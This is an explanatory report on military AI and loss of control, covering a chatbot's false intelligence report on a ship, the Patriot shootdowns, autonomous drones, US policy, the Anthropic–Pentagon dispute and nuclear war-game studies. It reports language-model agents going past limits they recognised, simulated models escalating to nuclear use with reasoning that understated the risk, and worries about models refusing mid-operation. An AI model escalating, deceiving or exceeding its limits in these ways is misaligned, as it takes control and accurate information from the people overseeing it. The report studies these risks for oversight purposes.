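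The senators also asked about a US strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly used outdated geographical data. According to the headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that even in 2017 it was hard to find people for the work. This suggests that the shortage of skilled checkers predates the chatbots and that faster production of reports will make it worse.

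Other inquiries may be relevant to the ship incident. *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026) reported in June that inspectors general were starting a broad review of the war, three months before the incident became public. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed briefing on AI in military operations, including the rules for keeping AI-related documents. Those rules matter because without a record of the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers, investigators could not establish whether the model invented the components, misread the manifest or answered a leading question.

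### Was it a loss of control?

The incident was not a loss of control in the usual sense. The chatbot answered a question and drafted a document. It could not launch an aircraft, had no apparent aim of its own, and did nothing to prevent anyone from checking its work. It malfunctioned, and people stopped the consequences before they caused serious harm. Intelligence agencies can make much the same mistake without AI, as the *Yinhe* affair shows. The Intercept has used the 2026 incident to argue against talk of rogue AI.

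The argument for calling the incident a loss of control starts with what the officers knew, rather than what the chatbot did. Humans took part at every stage, including an analyst, planners, aircrews and a boarding party. But for part of that time they were acting on a machine's error without knowing that there was a machine to supervise. Any of them could have refused to go on, but those who trusted the report had no reason to. This resembles passive loss of control.

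The first view fits this incident better. Passive loss of control means lasting dependence, and here officials could still examine the original intelligence, understand it and call off the operation. The second view would be more convincing if such errors were common and late checks were rare. The senators wrote that AI targeting platforms had "repeatedly" produced spurious outputs, and a newsletter passage reposted by Sommer (2026) cites a CNN source as saying that the ship was not an isolated case, but neither gives a count.

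On Apollo Research's scale, the incident is at most a Deviation, because the known harm was some wasted preparation. But the scale measures harm that has occurred, so it gives little weight to near misses. As an illustration, if a boarding had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war that cost $2 trillion, the expected loss would be $2 billion, above the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control. A limited war would have been a bounded loss of control at most, and the incident could have come near strict loss of control only if it had escalated to a catastrophic nuclear exchange.

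### Catching the error sooner

Several ordinary measures could have stopped the report well before the aircraft took off.

| Measure | When it could have caught the error | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot must quote the passage behind each factual claim | At the first answer | It may quote a real passage that does not support the claim |
| The analyst opens the original record for each important claim | Before writing the report | Analysts in a hurry may skip it |
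| A second analyst works out the finding again without AI | Before the report circulates | It needs scarce staff |
| The report marks which claims came from AI | When officers first read it | Readers may ignore a label that appears on everything |
| A named official confirms the original evidence before forces move | Before take-off | It costs time in a real emergency |

Checking a chatbot's findings need not cancel out the time it saves. A person may take weeks to find one suspicious entry among thousands of manifests, but only minutes to read an entry the chatbot has flagged. Checking works less well for ships that the chatbot wrongly clears, because nobody has a reason to look at them again. Commands could test for those mistakes by having people read a random sample of the manifests that the chatbot did not flag.

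These measures would catch an invented cargo, a typing error or a forged document planted by an enemy, so the case for them doesn't depend on a theory of rogue AI. A model that deceived its users on purpose would be harder to deal with, since it might choose misleading quotations or leave out its own contribution. An official could still find the lie by opening the original manifest, provided the model had no permission to alter it.

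## Weapons that select and engage targets

The officials who called off the boarding had time to recheck the original intelligence, but the crew of an air defence battery may have about a minute to decide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the highly automated Patriot missile system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft under that kind of time pressure. On March 23 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On April 2 another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

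### How Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles

Patriot's radar follows each object in the sky, and its computer compares the object's speed, height and path with written criteria for aircraft and several kinds of missile. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, not the object itself. The system also sends a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

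John Hawley, a psychologist who began studying the Patriot missile system for the Army in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot (a human is "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human is "on the loop"). Engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything approaching would be hostile, but Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace.

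The Tornado was the second of a pair, flying at night. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that Patriot had classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed. The ministry described the American crew as inexperienced, "heavily reliant on technology" and short of equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft (The Register, 2004). The rules let them fire in self-defence. The British inquiry estimated that they had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

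After that, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Ten days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that an automatic battery would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. A battery fired, and the interceptor flew towards the false target, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

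### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. The board blamed the shootdowns of coalition aircraft on three weaknesses. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries shared little information with other radars and could be "very much alone". The crews had learned to trust largely automatic software that was designed for heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in this war.

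Two of the eleven targets that Patriot engaged as missiles, or 18%, were friendly aircraft, even though it made only about one such mistake for every 20,000 flights. The arithmetic is the same as with the chatbot that screens 10,000 ships.

The board recommended more "operator oversight and control". Hawley agrees that crews trusted the system too much, but is much less confident that oversight can work. An Army general described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing found that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied.

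Hawley had warned of all this in a 1992 paper. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of what is written in the manual. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but he reports that it did not lengthen training much and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

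An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order before the F/A-18 was hit. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the shootdowns and several other military accidents partly to the way armed forces buy and develop software. Hawley says the Pentagon usually sets a weapon's requirements at the start and tests it with real operators near the end, when a redesign would cost too much.

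People also misidentified targets without computer assistance. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

### Written rules and learned ones

In 2003, Patriot classified targets using criteria that engineers had written, not criteria learned from data. After it shot down a British Tornado, the engineers could look up how it defined an anti-radiation missile and see that the definition was too broad for Iraq. A neural network that mistakes a tractor for a tank has no such definition to correct. Its developers can retrain it with more pictures of tractors, but the new version may make mistakes that the old one did not, so they have to retest the whole system.

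The lessons about human operators apply almost unchanged to learned systems. A soldier supervising one still has to stay alert through long periods of correct operation and know which mode it is in. Better recognition could make supervision harder, because the operator would see fewer mistakes and get less practice at catching them. When real targets are rare, a high proportion of alarms will still be false.

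### Drones that finish an attack alone

In the war in Ukraine, autonomy spread mainly because radio links kept failing. A small attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands. As it descends toward the target, hills and buildings may block the signal, and jammers on vehicles may drown it out. Without autonomy, the drone then usually crashes or misses.

By 2025 both sides were using software that could steer a drone through the last part of its flight. The pilot finds a target and locks on to it, typically from a few hundred metres away, and the drone follows that patch of the image until it hits. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. She found that people were still choosing the targets. That year the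 software company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits.

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could use AI to search for and select targets. Ukraine had an interest in publicising the threat, and a captured computer board is better evidence of what a drone might be able to do than of how often it does it.

Depending on its design, a drone that loses its link may fly home, land, carry on towards the target its pilot chose, or start looking for a target itself. A drone that locks on to the pilot's target at 500 metres and flies at 25 metres a second is beyond recall for 20 seconds, and will probably hit that target or something close to it. A drone that searches for its own target for half an hour at 100 kilometres an hour flies 50 kilometres. If its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide, it could attack anything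 resembling a target within 25 square kilometres, including vehicles that arrived after its launch.

None of this requires a large language model. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. A small drone has to recognise shapes quickly on a cheap chip, and a program that does only this cannot plan against its operators.

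### The US Navy's boats

The US Navy's uncrewed boats have had trouble with much simpler tasks than choosing targets. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one had stalled during a test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix the software, another uncrewed boat ran into it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the sea. People familiar with the incidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them.

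In another test off California, in May 2025, more than a dozen uncrewed boats stopped. According to the Wall Street Journal, their software had rejected its inputs and put the boats into idle as a precaution. Stopping is usually the safest response to a fault, but a drifting boat can endanger other ships and would be an easy target in combat.

### Beyond recall, or disobedient

Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but a shell that lands where the gunner aimed it is not out of control. The gunner exercised control before firing by choosing the target, checking what was near it and knowing how far shells tend to stray. The same reasoning applies to a drone that loses its link 20 seconds before impact, after its pilot has locked on to a tank. Nobody can stop the drone in that time, which meets many definitions of loss of control if they are read literally, but its commander accepted that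 limit when choosing the weapon.

A weapon disobeys if it receives a valid order to stop, is able to stop, and carries on. None of the cases above clearly fits that description. The Patriot battery in April followed its settings, which the officer had misunderstood. The towed boat is the closest case, but it accelerated because of a communication error between two programs, not because it had an aim of its own. Language model agents, such as the ones OpenAI was testing in July, have disobeyed in a fuller sense by recognising a limit and going past it. This would become a problem for weapons if armed forces put such agents in charge of them.

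The important safeguards for a weapon that nobody can recall come before launch. Commanders can limit where it may fly, how long it may search and what it may attack, and they can have it disarm itself when the time runs out. The drone in the example would cover a tenth of the area if it had three minutes to search instead of 30. A weapon that does not carry out orders needs a different remedy, such as a separate device, which the AI cannot alter, to cut power to the motor or the fuse.

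### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A supervised autonomous weapon does the same while an operator watches and can halt it, as with Patriot in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. A drone that follows a tank chosen by its pilot is therefore semi-autonomous, even after it loses contact with the pilot. The directive requires that a semi-autonomous weapon not select new targets after losing contact.

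The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, a commander can satisfy this by assessing the area, deciding that the weapon is lawful and suitable there, and launching it to find targets on its own. A person does not have to approve every shot, though many people read the requirement that way. The directive also doesn't ban any type of weapon, as a Pentagon official stressed to Breaking Defense (2023). Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this if there is an urgent military need.

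The flexible wording makes sense, since a ship under attack from 20 missiles cannot wait for 20 separate approvals. But "appropriate" sets no minimum. Patriot came under an older requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, developers considered it met by "a warm body at the system's control station". The directive's more concrete requirements probably offer better protection. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) lists several, including that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, allow termination and resist enemy manipulation.

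Those demands may now change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one purpose was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In late July, with the update still pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the definitions because people often confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons.

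CSIS argues for a broader change, in which the Pentagon would treat the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Under the current definitions, the rules for autonomous weapons may not cover a program that proposes hundreds of targets a day for people to approve, even if they approve nearly all of them.

Congress could put limits into law, which a president could not remove by memorandum. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep people in authority over lethal force. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

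### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon came into conflict with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over who should set the limits on the use of AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

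On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on the government, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

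Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them yet. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth's side argued that no vendor should be able to veto lawful operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a post by Todd Blanche of the Justice Department saying that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

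Courts have split over the government's blacklisting of Anthropic. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and struck down a designation under one law. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant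 the request.

The majority's concern is reasonable for AI in general but doesn't fit the facts about Anthropic well. Lin found that the company could not access the military's version of Claude, see directly how the Pentagon used it, or enforce its terms by technical means. The restrictions existed only in a contract. A model can still refuse a request because of its training, as Claude's commercial version did in 2025 with some requests from a US public health agency. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so changing supplier would not remove the danger of a refusal in combat.

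The Pentagon and Anthropic were both asking for control, in different senses. The Pentagon wanted a supplier that could not limit its choices, and Anthropic wanted the military not to rely on a model that might choose the wrong target. Giving the Pentagon that freedom would not resolve Anthropic's concern, because a general with full legal authority over a weapon still cannot control it if it does not work reliably.

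### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Many favour an agreement to ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest, for example by limiting the targets, duration and area of an attack. The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block a text.

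In November 2025, 156 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a non-binding resolution urging progress towards an agreement, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. The expert group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any protocol adopted there would bind only the states that later ratified it.

### Small wars and cautious commanders

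A treaty without the major military powers would still matter if the greatest danger came from smaller ones. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that wars other than direct conflicts between great powers could make loss of control of AI more likely in three ways. Armies short of time and money might deploy AI before it is safe. Weak governments might use it to replace officials and officers they no longer have, giving it more information and authority. The confusion of war could also make a failing system harder to notice and stop.

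The paper calls this its most speculative argument and puts no numbers on it. All three routes require the combatants to obtain highly capable AI. The paper also states the main objection, that armed forces want reliable and predictable weapons. If that preference is strong enough, even a desperate army will reject a weapon it cannot trust.

The war in Ukraine, which counts as such a war because only one side is a great power, supports both claims. Jamming pushed both armies to adopt autonomous guidance quickly. But they also adopted drones controlled through a thin optical fibre many kilometres long, which radio jamming does not affect. The fibre adds weight and can snag, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact. Armies that cared only about speed would have had less reason to accept these drawbacks.

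The United States, a great power, has shown the same preference for human control. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Soldiers also have personal reasons to want human control. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) draws on a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan to argue for keeping human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons.

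This makes the counterclaim persuasive for weapons that might turn on their own side, but commanders can value a weapon's predictability without valuing the ability to call it off. The enemy can jam the radio link that lets a pilot call off a drone, so an army may knowingly choose a drone that nobody can stop. The incentive is also weaker when the likely victims are civilians. An army has more reason to test whether a drone can recognise the army's own trucks than whether it can recognise a farmer's truck on the other side of the front.

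## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Armed forces have been much slower to automate nuclear weapons than drones, and there is no public evidence that any state lets an AI system decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Researchers have tested how language models would make that decision by putting them in charge of fictional countries in a crisis. In some tests the models used nuclear weapons almost every time, and in others almost never. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers set up the tests.

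### Eight countries, 14 days

Much of this research builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers invented eight countries, with names such as Red and Purple, and gave each a history and goals loosely resembling a real state's. One language model played all eight. Each turn stood for a day, and for 14 days the model chose each country's moves from 27 actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the model in its prompts that its actions would have real-world consequences, and did not mention a simulation.

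To measure escalation, the researchers sorted the actions into six levels and gave each level *x* a score:

score = 2ˣ − 4

De-escalation scores −2, ordinary business 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. Each country's scores are added up for the day, and the totals are averaged across the eight countries. Because a nuclear attack counts as much as five non-violent escalations, a high average can come from many hostile acts short of war.

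The team tested five models, with ten simulations for each of three starting points: a calm world, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack. GPT-3.5 escalated most. Its average escalation score in the calm world rose from 10 to 26, sometimes in sudden jumps. All the models tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack. For GPT-3.5 in the calm world, nuclear attacks made up 0.2% of actions, or more than one per two-week simulation on average.

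The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks, and its written reasoning for one was "We have it! Let's use it." No company would sell a model in that state, but the result suggests that safety training accounts for much of the other models' restraint.

### Payne's 21 games

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate test with newer models. He set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. The two sides loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

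On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each step a value between −95 and 1,000 but hid these values from the models. The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

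Every nuclear move also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushed it one to three steps further up the escalation ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew that the extra escalation was unintended.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached a threat to destroy cities or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
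| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

(A game that a model played against itself counts twice.)

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached tactical nuclear use or a higher step. Payne and King's College London's *artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* both report this as tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because two of the higher steps are threats against cities, which a model could make without having fired anything. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if those were three separate games with no nuclear use at all, nuclear weapons would still have been used in 17 games, or 81%.

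The models also never made a concession in more than 300 turns, even when they were losing. Eight of the 30 available steps were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest step any model chose was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. When one side used tactical nuclear weapons or took a more escalatory step, the other backed down only 18% of the time.

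GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games set to end after 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the tactical threshold every time and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training made the model less likely to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat outweighed this effect. However, the games with deadlines also had more alarming storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

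### What the models wrote

The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, most of it calm and practical. In one game Claude wrote, "I may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and threatened the enemy's cities in the same turn. Gemini, the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, threatened to attack population centres unless its opponent stopped, adding, "we either win together or perish together".

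GPT-5.2 described one set of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the game's accident rule then turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population. A person who approved the plan because of its careful wording would also have approved the risk of such an accident, which the wording left out.

These passages may not show why the models acted as they did. Payne made the models write their reasoning before choosing, so it could influence the choice, but he acknowledges that it is hard to tell real reasons from rationalisation.

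### How far the rules explain the results

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. A side that conceded while its opponent attacked lost territory, while a side that launched a nuclear strike lost some of its own forces but no points for civilian deaths. In one scenario, the models read that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". The essay *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, published on the forum LessWrong, criticises the study on these grounds and points out that the models stopped short of nuclear attacks on population centres in over 95% of games. That figure is correct only if the two accidental wars are excluded, which is fair when the question is what the models chose.

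*Age of LLM* (2026), a test built around a strategy game, shows that rules can affect how often wins are nuclear. In 18 matches under its early rules, every win was nuclear. After the designers made bases easier to capture and changed several other rules, 78% of wins were.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries run by AI players. The players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They resolved the crisis, and did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they admit that they cannot separate the effect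 of the goal from that of the free-form moves. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to separate the two effects.

Two further studies gave GPT-5.2 a single nuclear decision, with very different results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) made it the adviser to the only nuclear-armed side in the last round of a game. Launching guaranteed victory with no possible retaliation, and the prompt contained nothing about civilians. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs, even when its side was already winning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 escalation scenarios written by experts, with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

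Models also differ within the same test, so the setting cannot be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in Touchent's English game unless its side was losing. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. In a follow-up, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. A government that tested its system only in English could get a misleading result.

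Models' training data may also push them towards escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Deterrence also depends on enemies believing that a government would use its nuclear weapons, so governments exaggerate their willingness in public, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

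Few studies compare language models with people in these crises. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, which included no nuclear options. The two groups broadly agreed, but according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, the models could be more aggressive, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. Human players are an imperfect standard, since they also know that nobody will die. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to their own scenarios.

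All these studies used models older than GPT-6 Astra, so their percentages are a poor guide to the newest systems. The studies are better evidence that a model's advice depends on the goal, deadline and options it receives. In most of the games the models did roughly what the prompt asked, which was to win, so the results are weak evidence that a model would start a war for its own purposes. But a real government in a crisis would also give its AI system an objective, and probably a deadline.

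### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but adds that models already advise human strategists. Advice matters more when there is little time to question it. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15 minutes. After officers detect the launch, assess it and reach the president, the president may have only a few minutes to decide how to respond.

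Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, names early warning, intelligence analysis and missile defence as areas where AI could affect nuclear decisions. In early warning, satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch and radars then track the missile. On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. AI could help an officer in that position by comparing satellite, radar and intelligence data within seconds. However, there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to rely on data from simulations and test launches.

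In intelligence work, a model could sort thousands of reports and pass 20 to an adviser. If it ranked a report of routine maintenance at a missile base 21st, the adviser might see only that trucks were leaving the base, without the harmless explanation. Such an omission is harder to catch than an added claim, like the false report on the Chinese ship, because it leaves the adviser nothing suspicious to check.

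A model could also help draft the options that military planners put before a leader. The models in the study by Jensen and colleagues recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of their escalation answers, far more often than they recommended nuclear use. The researchers worry that such advice could make nuclear threats seem normal. They also asked each question five times, and the answers often changed. For 24% of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

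A planner who asked a model only once would not notice that its advice was unstable. Asking repeatedly takes little effort and would reveal the instability, but stable advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often.

Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, which is a serious argument for using AI. Garcia expects the opposite, because rivals would also speed up and leaders might feel forced to authorise a response before they understood the situation. The outcome depends partly on whether a country's nuclear forces can survive an attack, since leaders who could still retaliate afterwards, for example from submarines, have less reason to decide within minutes.

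### The flash war argument

In a "flash war", two automated systems would react to each other faster than people could intervene. The defence analyst Paul Scharre compares it to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to one another.

An invented example shows how it might happen. Countries A and B have warships close together, and both let software handle jamming and self-defence.

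| Time | Move |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A's drone mistakes the navigation radar on B's ship for a targeting radar and jams it |
| 2 seconds | The ship's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and aims a missile at the drone |
| 5 seconds | The drone detects this and fires at the ship's radar |
| 30 seconds | The ship shoots down the incoming missile and fires at the vessel that launched the drone |
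| 2 minutes | The vessel is on fire. A's software recommends moving nuclear missile launchers out of their bases, and officers agree |
| 6 minutes | B's early-warning software detects the launchers and raises its estimate of a nuclear attack |
| 10 minutes | The leaders of both countries get their first briefing |

Each program has followed its rules, and each government's log shows the other side starting the fight. Payne's accident rule created a similar problem because the opponent saw the higher move but not that it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of his games.

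The sequence depends on both countries having allowed software to fire on a nuclear-armed rival's forces without human approval. Armies already let software shoot down incoming missiles this way, as with Patriot in automatic mode, but attacking the ship that fired them is a much larger step. A navy could require a person to approve such an attack and still let its ships defend themselves. In the example, this requirement would have stopped the exchange at 30 seconds.

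Nothing in the table launches a nuclear weapon, either. The argument is more convincing as an account of how a small clash could leave leaders facing a crisis with bad information and little time than as a prediction of fully automatic nuclear war. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast. No one can halt two navies in the same way, so each government would have to build a pause into its own systems and trust that the other had done the same.

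### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The best-known promise came on November 16, 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over such decisions. Both governments included this statement in their written accounts of the meeting, but it is not a treaty and has no means of verification.

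The US Congress put a similar principle into the defence authorisation act for 2025. The act states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". This is a statement of policy and sets no penalty. Rivera and colleagues cite an earlier bill to require human oversight, which Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2023 but Congress did not pass.

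The Biden administration's rules went further, requiring a person in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" could extend the requirement beyond the launch itself to early warning and advice. In 2024 the administration repeated the rule in a framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25. The memorandum has since been revoked, so the framework's standing is in doubt.

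President Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that they had reached an agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved" in any military decisions made by "SI" (superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI). This was one official's spoken account, whereas both governments had put the 2024 promise in writing.

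Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 promise because it covers all military decisions. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" just by watching a screen, without the power to refuse that "control" implies. Read literally, Bessent's version would also rule out automatic missile defence, which neither country is likely to give up. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

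Governments may also have a reason to break such promises. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that an automated nuclear threat can be more believable because people have less power to call it off. A state that wanted this advantage would have to tell its enemy about the automation, so the breach would be public. Automation of early warning or planning could be kept secret.

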